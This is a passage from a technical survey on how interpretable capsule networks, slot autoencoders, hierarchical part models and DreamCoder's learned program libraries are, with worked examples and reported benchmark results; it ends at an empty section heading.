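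Mitterreiter and colleagues also trained networks with uniform routing, in which the couplings are equal and never change. On AffNIST, uniform routing was three to eight points more accurate in all 21 of the best designs, which they attribute to dead capsules wasting part of the network. On CIFAR10, routing by agreement was equal or better in all 21 designs they list, although they write that uniform routing performs better there too. In three of those designs, the uniform version scored between 13% and 21%, while the routed one scored 66% or above. Dead capsules were common on CIFAR10 as well, so they can't be the whole explanation. Routing evidently helps with photographs, but the couplings in the middle layers of the CIFAR10 network they examined were even more static than those for digits.

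### Why capsules die

Mitterreiter and colleagues trace the dead capsules to the way training corrects a network. Let L be the training error, u the vector of a capsule below the top layer, and Wⱼ the matrix that turns u into a vote ûⱼ. In simplified notation, the corrections are

∂L/∂u = Σⱼ (∂L/∂ûⱼ) Wⱼ

∂L/∂Wⱼ = (∂L/∂ûⱼ) u

The correction to the capsule is proportional to its matrices, and the correction to the matrices is proportional to the capsule. If the numbers in both are around 0.01, each receives about a hundredth of the signal that reaches the vote. If both are zero, neither is corrected. In the training records, capsules that became inactive never became active again. The digit capsules avoid this problem because the training error depends directly on their lengths.

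More capsules can die as layers are added. The best CIFAR10 model with two routing layers was 79% accurate, and the best with six was 43%. Larger images are also an obstacle, because the original design needs 1.5 million routing parameters for MNIST images but would need 44 billion for ImageNet-sized ones. The best ImageNet accuracy that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find for a capsule network was 60%, when other networks had reached about 90%.

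Their experiments cover only routing by agreement, with a different backbone and a slightly different shrinking function from the original. They expect other methods that compute shares in the same way to have similar problems, but did not test any. Still, the result is serious for an auditor. Diagrams of capsule networks look like parse trees, with many small capsules at the bottom and a few large ones at the top, but the diagrams show only what the network could compute. Training rewards identifying the right digit, which a network can do without parsing anything.

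### Pruning the routes

One response is to push training towards clean trees, since it doesn't produce them on its own. Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, rounded each coupling to one of a few levels, which turned the couplings to the predicted digit into a string of symbols. Two images with the same string have the same parse. In a CapsNet trained on MNIST, the 10,000 test images produced more than 8,000 different parses, so most images had a parse that no other image shared.

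As the network trains, routing entropy minimization removes connections that have little effect on the output. With about 86% of the parameters gone, accuracy was still 99.56%. The number of different parses fell from 904 to 12 for the digit 4, but only from 968 to 310 for the digit 8. The average entropy per digit fell from 9.53 bits to 4.16, roughly equivalent to going from 740 equally common parses to 18. Overlaying the images that shared a parse revealed common features, such as a similar slant.

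But low entropy doesn't make a parse informative. After one pass through the training data, CapsNet had an entropy of only 1.83 bits, because its couplings had barely moved from their equal starting values. The better argument for pruning is that it lowered entropy without losing accuracy, though on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, accuracy dropped from 58.5% to 54.0%.

Renzulli and colleagues ran these tests with and without CapsNet's decoder. With the decoder, pruning left the entropy almost unchanged. When the decoder has to redraw an image from a digit capsule, the capsule needs to carry more detail about that image, and the simple parses seem to depend on leaving that detail out. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped the decoder, the generative part of the network, would make its parses easier to read.

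### Wholes that predict their parts

Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues (2019), in *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders*, had already taken a different approach and reversed the direction of prediction. Their model learns by reproducing images, without labels. The first stage has a set of small learned templates. It estimates which ones are present in an image and where, then moves, rotates and stretches them to rebuild it. In the second stage, objects predict the poses of these parts:

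pose of part = (pose of object relative to viewer) × (pose of part relative to object)

If a bicycle tilts, only the first factor has to change. Training adjusts both stages to make the image and the poses of its parts as probable as possible. Unlike CapsNet, this is fully a compositional generative model. It needs no routing passes, because each part is modeled as a mixture of predictions from different objects, and the object with the most probable prediction can serve as the part's parent.

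On MNIST, the 24 learned templates look like pen strokes, although the model had no recordings of pen movements like those BPL relied on. The objects also sorted the digits by class. Kosiorek and colleagues used labels only to name the resulting clusters, which matched the true digit 98.7% of the time. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 55%, close to the best method then available. On AffNIST, a model trained on shifted digits reached 92.2%.

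On CIFAR10 the stacked autoencoder reached 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 57.6% for the best rival. Kosiorek and colleagues suggest that fixed templates are too crude for real objects and that the model cannot describe a background. *Unsupervised Part Representation by Flow Capsules* (2020) addresses the second problem by learning parts from motion, since pixels that move together probably belong together. Its capsules classified images better than the stacked autoencoder did, especially against textured backgrounds.

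The stacked autoencoder can use each template only once per image, so it would need two separate wheel templates for a bicycle. Unlike Zhu and Mumford's bicycle program, the model also does not use the objects it finds to revise the parts while it interprets an image.

### Capsules with medical names

Another approach is to specify in advance what each capsule represents. *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (2019) introduced X-Caps, which assesses lung nodules in CT scans. Each capsule represents a visual attribute that radiologists have scored, and the network uses these capsules to rate the nodule from 1 to 5. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée et al., 2024) examines Proto-Caps, which also uses attributes that radiologists consider important for judging malignancy, including how round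 the nodule is and whether it has spikes. Proto-Caps shows the user a score for each attribute next to example images.

People chose these attributes and supplied the scores, so the system did not discover them. The list is also flat, with no parse tree, because roundness and texture are properties of the whole nodule.

In *ParseCaps*, Geng, Wang and Xu (2024) try to give capsules both names and a hierarchy. Their routing sets weak couplings to exactly zero, and each layer has fewer but longer capsules than the one below. They call the result "parse-tree-like" rather than a parse tree because a capsule can still have several parents. Allowing only one parent caused overfitting and lost too many features. On brain tumor scans, the network was 99.4% accurate, compared with 92.2% for CapsNet and 94.9% for the best ordinary network they list.

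At the top of the network, a global capsule represents the whole image, and each of its numbers stands for a medical concept. But as Geng and colleagues describe the design, the diagnosis comes from a separate set of class capsules, while the global capsule feeds a decoder that redraws the image. The concepts could therefore be accurate without being the reason for the diagnosis. X-Caps makes its diagnosis from the named capsules, so it is less exposed to this problem.

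Other recent designs concentrate on accuracy. *MSPCaps* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2025) feeds capsules from fine, medium and coarse versions of an image into a routing method that needs no repeated passes. The large model reached 92.9% on CIFAR10, so capsule networks have improved considerably on photographs since 2017. With the original routing, accuracy fell only to 92.6%. A small version reached 88.7% with all three scales and 87.5% with the coarse one alone, so most of the improvement seems to come from the backbone. Hu and colleagues also report how the network withstands deliberately misleading images, but they do not test whether its routing forms a parse tree.

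### GLOM, an imaginary system

Hinton gave up on the original design. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), he wrote that capsules lacked the signature of practical ideas "which just want to work". He blamed this on giving each type of part its own capsule. A car's headlight and a face's eye look alike and sit in similar places. If they share a capsule, its activity can't distinguish a car from a face, but if they have separate capsules, the network can't reuse what it has learned about one for the other. Interchangeable capsules, like the slots in slot attention, avoid this choice, but the network then has to assign each object to a capsule.

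Hinton proposed an alternative called GLOM, which he described as an imaginary system. Every location in the image has its own stack of vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. At a location on the rim of a bicycle wheel, one vector might represent the rim, the next the wheel and the next the bicycle. The network repeatedly updates each vector by averaging four things: a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, the vector's previous value, and the vectors at the same level in similar nearby locations. Neighboring vectors should converge into islands of near-identical values. All the locations on the wheel would share one vector at the wheel level, and all those on the bicycle would share one at the level above. Each island is a node of the parse tree, so the tree can change from image to image without any routing.

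Hinton expected a working version to make networks much easier to interpret, but building one has proved difficult. *FEDPARTWHOLE* (Radwan and Shehata, 2024) describes an earlier implementation, Agglomerator, as promising on toy datasets but poor on natural images. The paper's own network, CCNet, trains on pictures in three styles, such as photographs and cartoons, then classifies pictures in a fourth. Its accuracy averaged 75.7%, compared with 34.8% for Agglomerator and 55.0% for an ordinary network of similar size.

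CCNet, however, takes its hierarchy from the output of Segment Anything, a separate model trained on more than a billion outlined regions, which can outline an object, its parts and their parts. An image encoder turns these outlines into the first set of vectors, and CCNet updates them once. The islands that Radwan and Shehata display as evidence of a learned hierarchy come from before that update, so Segment Anything and the encoder produced them, though they may still be a good parse of the image.

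Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*, still call an implementation of GLOM elusive. They report that in their own earlier system, the vectors collapsed towards the same value and attempts to outline objects failed completely. They now propose representing the relation between a part and its whole by the angle between the two vectors. The vectors may rotate, but the angle should stay fixed, which Modi and Rawat call a canonical lock.

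Modi and Rawat leave the quantitative results to a later paper. In their small demonstrations, a network starts with one whole and three parts, and the parts settle at right angles to the whole after 30 to 60 steps. They acknowledge the objection that two random vectors with many dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle anyway, and reply that one could train a network to reach any angle. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the right angles in the demonstrations encode anything about parts and wholes.

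### Auditing a capsule

The best evidence that CapsNet learns anything interpretable comes from the 16 numbers inside each digit capsule. Sabour and colleagues changed them one at a time and had the decoder redraw the digit. One number almost always controlled the digit's width, and others controlled details such as the size of the loop in a 6. Some mixed several properties. There is no comparable evidence for the first-layer capsules, and because they are always on, it would be wrong to label any of them "stroke present".

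The couplings meet at least a minimal condition for faithfulness, because the network uses them to calculate its answer. Uniform routing also succeeds on AffNIST, so a network can work without selective couplings, but Mitterreiter and colleagues trained those networks separately, so the result doesn't show whether a network trained with selective couplings relies on them. A direct test would reroute one stroke to a different digit in a trained CapsNet and check whether the answer changes as the tree predicts.

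Training stacked capsule autoencoders can be fragile. Over ten runs on shifted digits, the full model's accuracy varied by only about a third of a percentage point around 98.7%. When Kosiorek and colleagues left out the random noise that pushes capsules towards being clearly on or off, the average fell to 78.5% and the standard deviation rose to 23 percentage points. The full model's consistent accuracy does not establish that each run learned the same templates.

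Even where their parts are readable, these models represent only a narrow range of image content. For house numbers and CIFAR10, the stacked autoencoder had to reproduce only the edges in each image, so its parts describe outlines and leave out most surfaces. CapsNet also cannot represent two copies of the same digit in one image.

The decoder helps somewhat with correction. For a 5 that CapsNet had mistaken for a 3, Sabour and colleagues redrew the image from both capsules, and the two drawings showed how the strokes could support either reading. That explains the mistake but doesn't provide a way to fix it. The named medical capsules are more promising, because a radiologist who sees a low score for spikes on a visibly spiky nodule knows which number is wrong. In X-Caps, correcting that number should also change the diagnosis.

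## Slot and part models learned from images without labels

Radiologists supply the named concepts for medical capsule networks. Without such concepts, a model that learns only from images may reproduce every image well and still divide their contents in a way that no person would. Whether it can learn divisions that people would recognize depends on the assumptions its designers build in.

### Why images alone are not enough

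*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) considers models in which a few independent numbers, called latents, generate each image. A representation is disentangled if changing one true factor, such as the size of an object, changes only one number in the representation. The paper proves that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from images alone without assumptions about both the model and the data.

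Suppose z₁ sets the size of a ball and z₂ sets its height in the picture, and each independently follows the standard bell curve. Their joint probability density is

p(z₁, z₂) = exp(−(z₁² + z₂²) / 2) / 2π

This depends only on how far the point (z₁, z₂) is from the origin, so rotating the axes does not change it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new latents:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

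These are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second decoder could take u₁ and u₂, undo the rotation and draw the ball, and it would produce the same images equally often. Yet each of its latents mixes size and height. When the ball grows from z = (1, 1) to z = (2, 1), u changes from (1.41, 0) to (2.12, 0.71). An auditor who increased only u₁ would see the ball both grow and rise. More images would not distinguish the two decoders, because both fit any collection equally well. The theorem also covers latents with other distributions, such as uniform ones, but the construction then takes more than a rotation.

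Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven simple datasets. The random seed and the tuning mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree. The theorem doesn't rule out success, but a model can succeed only if its assumptions happen to suit its images.

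### Slots and additive decoders

One such assumption is that a scene consists of separate objects. A slot is a block of latents meant to hold one object or concept, so a street scene might have one slot for a bicycle and another for a car. Most slot models are autoencoders. An encoder turns the image into slots, a decoder redraws the image from them, and the model is trained to make the copy accurate. In Slot Attention, a widely used encoder module from 2020, the slots compete for patches of the image. A typical decoder draws a separate picture for each slot, with a mask that sets how much the slot contributes to each pixel. Slots are interchangeable, unlike the digit capsules in CapsNet, so any slot can hold any object.

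Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, analyzed a simpler decoder that draws each slot separately and adds up the pictures:

f(z) = f¹(z₁) + f²(z₂) + … + fᴷ(z_K)

Here each z is a whole slot, which may contain one latent or many. With one latent per slot, additivity can rule out the rotation. Suppose the brightness of some pixel is z₁². In terms of the rotated latents, that is

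z₁² = u₁²/2 + u₁u₂ + u₂²/2

The middle term depends on both latents at once, so it can't be written as a function of u₁ plus a function of u₂, and an additive decoder with the rotated latents can't reproduce this pixel. If the brightness were z₁, the rotated version would be (u₁ + u₂)/√2, which is additive, and the ambiguity would return. The proof therefore requires the true decoder to be sufficiently nonlinear. It also assumes perfect reconstruction, the right number of latents, and training scenes that form one connected region, so that the model can't swap its slots between separate groups of images.

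Additivity also determines what unseen combinations look like. Take a single pixel with these invented brightness values:

| | Snow | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 9 | ? |
| Camel | 7 | 4 |

In an additive model, replacing the camel with a penguin changes the pixel by the same amount on every background. On snow the change is 9 − 7 = 2, so the penguin in the desert must give 4 + 2 = 6. This result doesn't depend on how much of the 7 comes from the camel and how much from the snow. A decoder that isn't restricted to be additive could fit the three known values and produce any value for the fourth.

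Lachapelle and colleagues tested this with pictures of two balls that moved up and down. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half. A model with an additive decoder could still draw that arrangement, but one with an ordinary decoder could not. The additive models' latents matched the true heights with a score of 91.5 out of 100 on familiar arrangements and 89.5 on new ones. The ordinary models scored 70.6 and 73.7, although they also reconstructed the training images accurately. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a model has found the right concepts.

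An additive decoder cannot represent one object hiding another. If the penguin covers the pixel, the pixel should be 9 on any background, so the prediction of 6 is wrong. When the balls could also move sideways, the researchers removed every image in which one ball hid the other. Masked decoders can handle some occlusion, but their masks depend on all the slots, so these decoders are not additive and the proof does not cover them.

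### Letting concepts interact

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relaxed the assumption. Their principle is that the parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than different concepts do. The front half of a car can't move without the back half if it is to remain a car, but a car can move down a street without changing the buildings. Different objects still affect each other a little, as when a shiny cube reflects the cylinder next to it. The decoders they allow have the form

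f(z) = Σ fᵏ(zₖ) + Σ c_α z^α

The first sum is the additive decoder. The second contains products of latents from different slots. Each product has at most n latents and a constant c_α for each pixel. If n is 1, there are no such products and the decoder is additive. If n is 2, a pixel may depend on the height of the penguin multiplied by the brightness of the ground, for example. The case n = 0 is stricter, and each pixel can depend on only one slot. The theory also requires that no slot can be split into two pieces that interact as simply as separate slots do, since such a slot would hold two concepts. Brady and colleagues proved their results for n up to 2 and conjecture that they hold for larger n.

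A more flexible model needs more information from its training images. If we code the camel and the snow as 0 and the penguin and the desert as 1, and add a term c × animal × background to the pixel value, that term is zero in all three known pictures. They therefore fit any value of c, and the penguin in the desert becomes 6 + c. The model can estimate c only if the animal and background latents vary together somewhere in the training data. Once it has c, it can use the same value for combinations it has never seen.

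Under these conditions, the model recovers the true slots up to relabeling and re-parameterization. The penguin may be in slot 1 or slot 3, and the numbers inside its slot may be any reversible transformation of the true ones. Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of a ball whose true latents are its horizontal and vertical positions, x and y. A learned slot could hold x + y and x − y instead and still satisfy the theorem. The proof also doesn't provide names, such as "ball" for the slot or "height" for a number inside it.

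To apply the theory to larger images, Brady and colleagues used a Transformer decoder, in which each pixel divides its attention among the slots. They added a penalty equal to the sum of the pairwise products of these shares. A pixel split evenly between two slots adds 0.25 to the penalty, a 90–10 split adds 0.09, and a pixel that uses only one slot adds nothing. Another penalty limits how much information the slots carry.

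They tested the model on CLEVR6, a set of computer-drawn scenes with up to six simple solids that cast shadows and reflections. For each pixel, they measured what share of its sensitivity came from the slot that affected it most. The average was 54.8% with neither penalty, 80.3% with only the information limit, 51.6% with only the attention penalty, and 83.8% with both. The attention penalty, which was designed to follow from the theory, therefore added little here. This does not refute the theory, because the information limit can also reduce interactions indirectly. Slot Attention with a decoder that draws each slot separately reached 95.3%, a cleaner separation, but failed to draw the reflections.

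### Recognizing a penguin in the desert

In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model needs a decoder to recognize new combinations of familiar things. They call a method generative if it uses its decoder to find the slots through analysis by synthesis, and non-generative if it relies on an encoder that maps pixels straight to slots. They assumed that the true image-making process has the form given above and asked what each kind of model needs to recognize a penguin in the desert after seeing penguins only on snow.

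The answer is simple for a decoder. Its input consists of slots, and every new combination consists of slots the model has already seen. For an additive decoder, the required constraint is

∂²f / ∂zₖ∂zₗ = 0 for any two different slots k and l

A designer can impose this on the penguin and desert slots before any picture of a penguin in a desert exists.

An encoder takes pixels as input. Realistic images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and the matching constraint on the encoder depends on the surface's direction at each point. No one knows that direction for images of penguins in deserts without seeing such images. Brady and colleagues prove that the constraint disappears without this information. If the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of latents, the first and second derivatives of a correct encoder at a given point can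 be almost anything. The images in their experiments have 150,528 pixel values, which meets this condition for scenes with up to 53 true latents.

Changing the network design doesn't easily solve this problem. The paper considers the simpler case of equal numbers of pixels and latents. In that case, any family of encoders that can invert every additive decoder, and that also contains the sum of any two of its members, can approximate every continuous function. Choosing such a family therefore rules out almost no functions.

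The experiments used PUG, a collection of realistic computer-generated images. Each image used shows two animals on a background. The set has 32 kinds of animal, ten backgrounds and five colors or textures. The researchers excluded from training certain combinations of animal and background, animal and texture, or animal and animal. An answer counted as correct only if it named both animals and the background. All the models below were at least 99.8% accurate on familiar combinations. The table gives their accuracy on new combinations when trained from scratch.

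| Slot encoder | Training | New backgrounds | New textures | New animal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | with labels | 0.002% | 53.2% | 98.0% |
| Transformer | with labels | 0.008% | 64.8% | 95.9% |
| Transformer | by redrawing images | 7.9% | 56.3% | 99.9% |

On new backgrounds, the models trained with labels were right on fewer than three images in 32,000. A model that recognized both animals and guessed the background at random would be right about 10% of the time, so the models had probably learned to use the background as evidence for the animal, or the animal as evidence for the background. New pairs of animals were easy for them. The animals never overlapped in the images, which corresponds to the strict case of n = 0.

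The model in the last row has a decoder, but it counts as non-generative here because only its encoder interprets the new images. The researchers then used the decoder in two ways. One was generative replay, in which they shuffled slots from different training images, drew the new combinations with the decoder, and trained the encoder to recover the slots from the drawings. This let them train the encoder on images such as a penguin in the desert without needing a photograph of one. Accuracy on new backgrounds rose from 7.9% to 83.4%.

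The other method, gradient-based search, starts from the encoder's guess and adjusts the slots until the decoder's output matches the image. It further improved accuracy on new backgrounds and also helped with new textures. The search also rewarded confident predictions from the classifier that assigns labels to the slots, so the gains may not come from the decoder alone.

Replay still reached 78.5% with a more flexible decoder that lacked the attention penalty, so the exact mathematical form seems to matter less in practice than the theory might suggest. Slots mattered more, since search helped much less with a model that stored the whole scene in a single block of latents.

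Non-generative models also improved greatly when they started from encoders pretrained on other images. Encoders pretrained on more images generally produced larger gains, and the best of these models handled new combinations well. This kind of generalization therefore does not require a decoder, though using one can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Brady and colleagues could not isolate the effect of scale, because the pretrained encoders differed in design and training method as well as in data.

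They list several other limits. Strong occlusion can make it impossible to recover the slots from an image, and complex shadows or reflections may not fit their formula. PUG images are much simpler than real photographs, for which no one has a complete list of the true factors. Search is also slow, taking roughly five seconds per image (750 steps of about 215 milliseconds each for a batch of 32 images).

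### Trees of learned parts

Slots give a flat list of objects. *Generative Hierarchical Models for Parts, Objects, and Scenes* (Deng, Zhi and Ahn, 2019) introduced RICH, which learns a tree with the scene at the top, objects below it and parts at the bottom. Every node has an appearance vector, and every link has a pose that places the child within its parent. The parts come from a small set of learned templates. RICH finds each object before dividing it into parts, so it avoids the routing problem of capsule networks. The three levels are fixed in advance, and each node can have at most four children.

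RICH learned from artificial scenes with one to four objects built from three basic shapes. On flat scenes it found more than 99.8% of both objects and parts. On three-dimensional scenes it found 96% of objects and 91% of parts, but 17% of the parts it reported did not match a real one, largely because it tended to split long cylinders in two. It also sometimes merged overlapping objects. A detection counted as correct if its center was within ten pixels of the true center, so these figures do not show whether RICH chose the right template. In one scene, an object was mostly hidden, and RICH added a ball of the same color as the part that was visible. Like the handlebars that Zhu and Mumford's program filled in, the ball was a guess based on typical examples.

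Fisher and Rao (2023), in *Recursive neural programs*, build images from parts and subparts. A vector for the whole image goes into a network that produces the weights of two smaller networks. One generates a sequence of parts, and the other rotates, stretches and positions them. Each part is itself a vector that goes through the same process to produce subparts. The model learned to redraw handwritten digits, Omniglot characters, pictures of clothing and small photographs of objects. After training on every digit except one, it could draw the missing digit once its encoder was adjusted, without changes to the networks that generate parts.

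The trees are easy to display, but the model's design determines much of their shape, because parts must be smaller than the whole and each level produces a fixed number of them. A person can draw a 4 with three straight lines, but in one published example the model used four strokes of four lines each. Fisher and Rao do not test whether people would divide the images the same way. They trained the model on single objects without background clutter and say that busier images would require changes to it.

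### Searching with a diffusion model

Some researchers want fuller descriptions of images than slots and trees provide. Williams (2023), in *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding*, argues for explaining an image through three-dimensional objects, lighting and camera settings, because such a description is interpretable and editable. Inferring this description from an image is perhaps the hardest problem for this approach.

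Wang, Dauwels and Du (2025), in *Compositional Scene Understanding through Inverse Generative Modeling*, extended the use of diffusion models as classifiers from single labels to several concepts at once. Each concept has its own component, which predicts the noise added to the image. If cₖ is the k-th concept and ε is the true noise, the best description minimizes the average of

|ε − Σ ε(noisy image, cₖ)|²

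For a scene of simple solids, each concept is the position of one object. The program starts from several random sets of positions, improves them step by step and drops the sets that fit badly. To count the objects, it tries different numbers of positions and keeps the number that gives the smallest error.

After training on scenes with three to five objects, the diffusion method located 94.7% of the objects in similar scenes and 85.3% in scenes with six to eight. Slot Attention located 80.4% and 53.3%. With only one random start, the diffusion method located 72.8% in scenes with three to five objects, which means many of its errors came from the search getting stuck. The gains were smaller for faces. After training on women's faces, the model correctly judged all three of hair color, glasses and smiles for 65.6% of men, against 62.2% for an ordinary classifier. Stable Diffusion, an existing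 image generator, correctly identified which two of dog, cat and rabbit appeared in a photograph 87.3% of the time without further training, though there were only three possible answers.

In all of these tests, people supplied the concepts as coordinates, face labels or written prompts. The method therefore finds known concepts in new images but does not discover new ones. It also treats the concepts as independent, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores interactions between objects.

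### Auditing a slot

A model can recover a slot correctly without making its contents interpretable. In the PUG experiments, each slot has 64 numbers. A simple readout trained on labels can extract "penguin" from them, and replay can move the whole penguin onto sand. Neither shows which numbers represent the beak, and the decoder that turns them into pixels is an ordinary multilayer network. In the texture test, a blue elephant combines a familiar animal with a familiar color, but both are in the same slot. Replay was not an option there because there was no simple way to exchange one without the other.

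The evidence that learned components match meaningful concepts is strongest for whole objects. On CLEVR6, the pixels that each slot controlled matched the true objects with a score of 96.5, where 100 is perfect. But a person or a labeled readout still has to name the components, and the names can be inaccurate. RICH split cylinders, for example, so a learned part may be only half of what its label suggests.

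Deleting a slot from an additive decoder removes that slot's contribution without changing the others, so the slot structure accurately describes how the model generates an image. We learn much less from it about how the encoder chose the slots. The PUG encoders could rely on snow to fill a "penguin" slot and still fill it correctly across many snowy pictures. This reliance would show up only in pictures with a new background.

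Stability is weaker in practice than in the theorems. Even if two training runs meet every condition, their slots can differ in order and hold different values, so an auditor can't expect individual latents to match. Lachapelle and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, and the additive models' scores on the simplest images had a standard deviation of about 11 points. Brady and colleagues excluded Slot Attention from their unsupervised experiments because it separated objects inconsistently.

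Slot autoencoders have to account for every pixel, so they cover more than a CompositionalNet's feature map does. However, the only readable parts of that account are which slots are present and which pixels they affect, along with positions and templates in RICH. Wang and colleagues' method reports where the solids are but not their shapes or colors.

Replay is the most useful tool for correction. Someone who learns that a model fails on penguins in deserts can use it to generate training images of that combination instead of collecting them. Comparing the decoder's drawing with the original photograph may also reveal the mistake without a label, for example when theoriginal shows a penguin on sand and the drawing shows one on snow. An error inside a slot is harder to repair. Search may find better numbers for a blue elephant, but a person who wanted to change only its color would not know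 which of the slot's 64 numbers to edit.

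## DreamCoder and the learning of program libraries

A program that draws an elephant could take the color as an argument, a value it receives when it runs. A person could find and edit that value much more easily than the numbers in a slot. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) introduced a system that learns to solve problems by writing programs. Unlike Bayesian Program Learning, DreamCoder extends its vocabulary as it solves problems. When several solutions contain the same piece of code, the system can store that piece as a function in a library and use it in later programs.

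### Searching, compressing and dreaming

DreamCoder starts with a set of tasks and a few primitives, such as "add" and "first item of a list". A task is usually a handful of inputs with their correct outputs. DreamCoder learns by repeating a cycle of three phases, which Ellis and colleagues named after waking and sleep.

In the wake phase, DreamCoder searches for a program that solves each task. A neural network called the recognition model estimates from the task's examples which functions the solution needs. DreamCoder then tries programs in order of their estimated probability and keeps up to five solutions per task. In the abstraction phase, it finds code that recurs in these solutions and adds it to the library. In the dreaming phase, it trains the recognition model, half on tasks it has already solved and half on "fantasies". To make the fantasies, it assembles random programs from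 the library, runs them to create new tasks and then solves those tasks. It needs them because it typically has only 100 to 200 real tasks, too few to train a neural network well.

The library reduces search by shortening programs, and the recognition model reduces it by narrowing the choice of functions at each step. The number of candidate programs is roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step. A task that needs eight function calls, with ten functions to choose from, has 10⁸, or 100 million, candidates. Adding five library functions raises the choice to 15, but if they shorten the program to three calls, there are only 15³, or 3,375, candidates. If the recognition model also rules out all but five functions at each step, 125 remain.

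In one published example, DreamCoder learned to sort a list of numbers. Its solution takes 32 function calls when written in the original primitives, and a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it. The solution takes only five calls with the learned library, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes.

### When a fragment pays for itself

DreamCoder could make every program short by storing each complete solution as a function, but the library would then be as long as the solutions. It therefore minimizes the combined length of the library and the programs:

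total cost = −log P(L) + Σₓ min −log [P(x | ρ) P(ρ | L)]

Here L is the library, x is a task and ρ is a program that solves it. The first term is the length of the library. The second adds up the lengths of the programs, each written in the shortest equivalent form that DreamCoder can find. For tasks with exact answers, P(x | ρ) is 1 when the program gets every example right, so it adds nothing to the total.

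The table shows a slightly simplified version of a small example from *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022). Each number, variable, operation and function name counts as one symbol.

| Original program | Symbols | With the new function | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + (2 + 4) × 2 | 7 | f(2 + 4, 2) | 5 |
| 3 + 4 × (3 + x) | 7 | f(4, 3 + x) | 5 |
| 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)) | 9 | 2 × f(x, 2 + 1) | 7 |

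The new function is f(a, b) = 3 + a × b. Its definition takes five symbols to store. Each use saves two, because the name f replaces the 3, the plus sign and the multiplication sign. Two uses save four symbols, one fewer than the definition takes, so adding the function reduces the total number of symbols only if it is used at least three times.

As with learned image grammars, the result may not be a concept people have a word for, and "3 plus a product" is not one. If the next batch of programs used 4 instead of 3, the best fragment would be different.

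Programs can also share an idea even when their code looks different. DreamCoder solved two early tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number, with clumsy programs that had little visible in common. It then represented about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting them in a data structure with about a million nodes. In one rewriting, both programs contained the same code for applying an operation to each item in a list. This function, called "map", is a basic tool of modern programming.

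### From text editing to physics

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains, including list processing, text editing, drawing, building block towers and finding physical laws. A typical text-editing task is to learn from examples how to turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 test problems within ten minutes each. After learning, it solved 79.6%, and the average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Given an hour and eight processors per problem, DreamCoder solved 84.3%, and the winner of the competition that supplied the problems solved 82.4%. DreamCoder used one learned library for all the problems, although the competition provided a separate hand-made set of primitives for each.

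In the drawing tasks, a program had to move a pen to reproduce an image. After 20 cycles, the library included functions for polygons, circles and spirals, which took properties such as size as arguments. It also included a function for radial symmetry, which took another drawing program as input and repeated its drawing around a center. In the tower tasks, DreamCoder learned functions for arches, staircases and bridges. It solved nearly all the test tasks in both domains. No alternative solved more than 60%, including versions of DreamCoder that lacked the recognition model or the ability to add functions.

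Nobody labeled the polygons or the arches, so DreamCoder discovered these concepts in a stronger sense than most of the image grammars discovered theirs. But people built the drawing tasks from a few families of shapes, and the functions in the learned library correspond to those families. A messier set of drawings might not yield such tidy concepts.

In the physics experiment, DreamCoder had to find 60 laws and mathematical identities, taken from students' exam sheets, from numerical data. It started with arithmetic and a few general functions for lists, and after eight cycles it had found 93% of the laws. It first learned to add vectors and take their inner products, then built a general form of the inverse-square law and used it for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. However, the data already contained the right quantities, so DreamCoder did not have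 to work out what to measure.

In the most minimal experiment, DreamCoder started with a subset of the primitives of Lisp, a programming language from the 1950s. It solved all 20 introductory programming tasks and reinvented standard functions such as map, but this took about a year of total processor time. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning so much from so few primitives is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and they recommend starting with richer built-in knowledge.

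### Reading a learned library

DreamCoder's sorting program is built from functions that an auditor can run separately. It calls a function that finds the n-th largest number in a list. That function calls one that finds the maximum, which relies on "filter", a function that keeps only the items that pass a test. If the sorted lists came out with repeated numbers missing, the auditor could try the n-th-largest function on the list 5, 5, 2, find that it skips the second 5, and repair it. The repair would also change every other program that calls the function, and the auditor could identify those programs in advance by searching the code.

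The functions in DreamCoder's library have numbers instead of names, their arguments are placeholders such as $0 and $1, and they come with no statement of purpose. The programs are written in lambda calculus, a compact notation for functions that few people outside computer science can read. A function that draws a circle looks the same whether the tasks called for wheels or coins, so an auditor has to infer its purpose from the tasks that use it.

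Short definitions can also be misleading. A function deep in the library may take up only one line, but to understand it a reader has to know what the functions it calls do, and what those functions call. Across domains, Ellis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the depth of a library and the share of tasks solved. Deeper libraries are harder to read but tend to solve more tasks, so an auditor can't expect a shallower library to perform as well.

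### Stitch, LILO and the value of names

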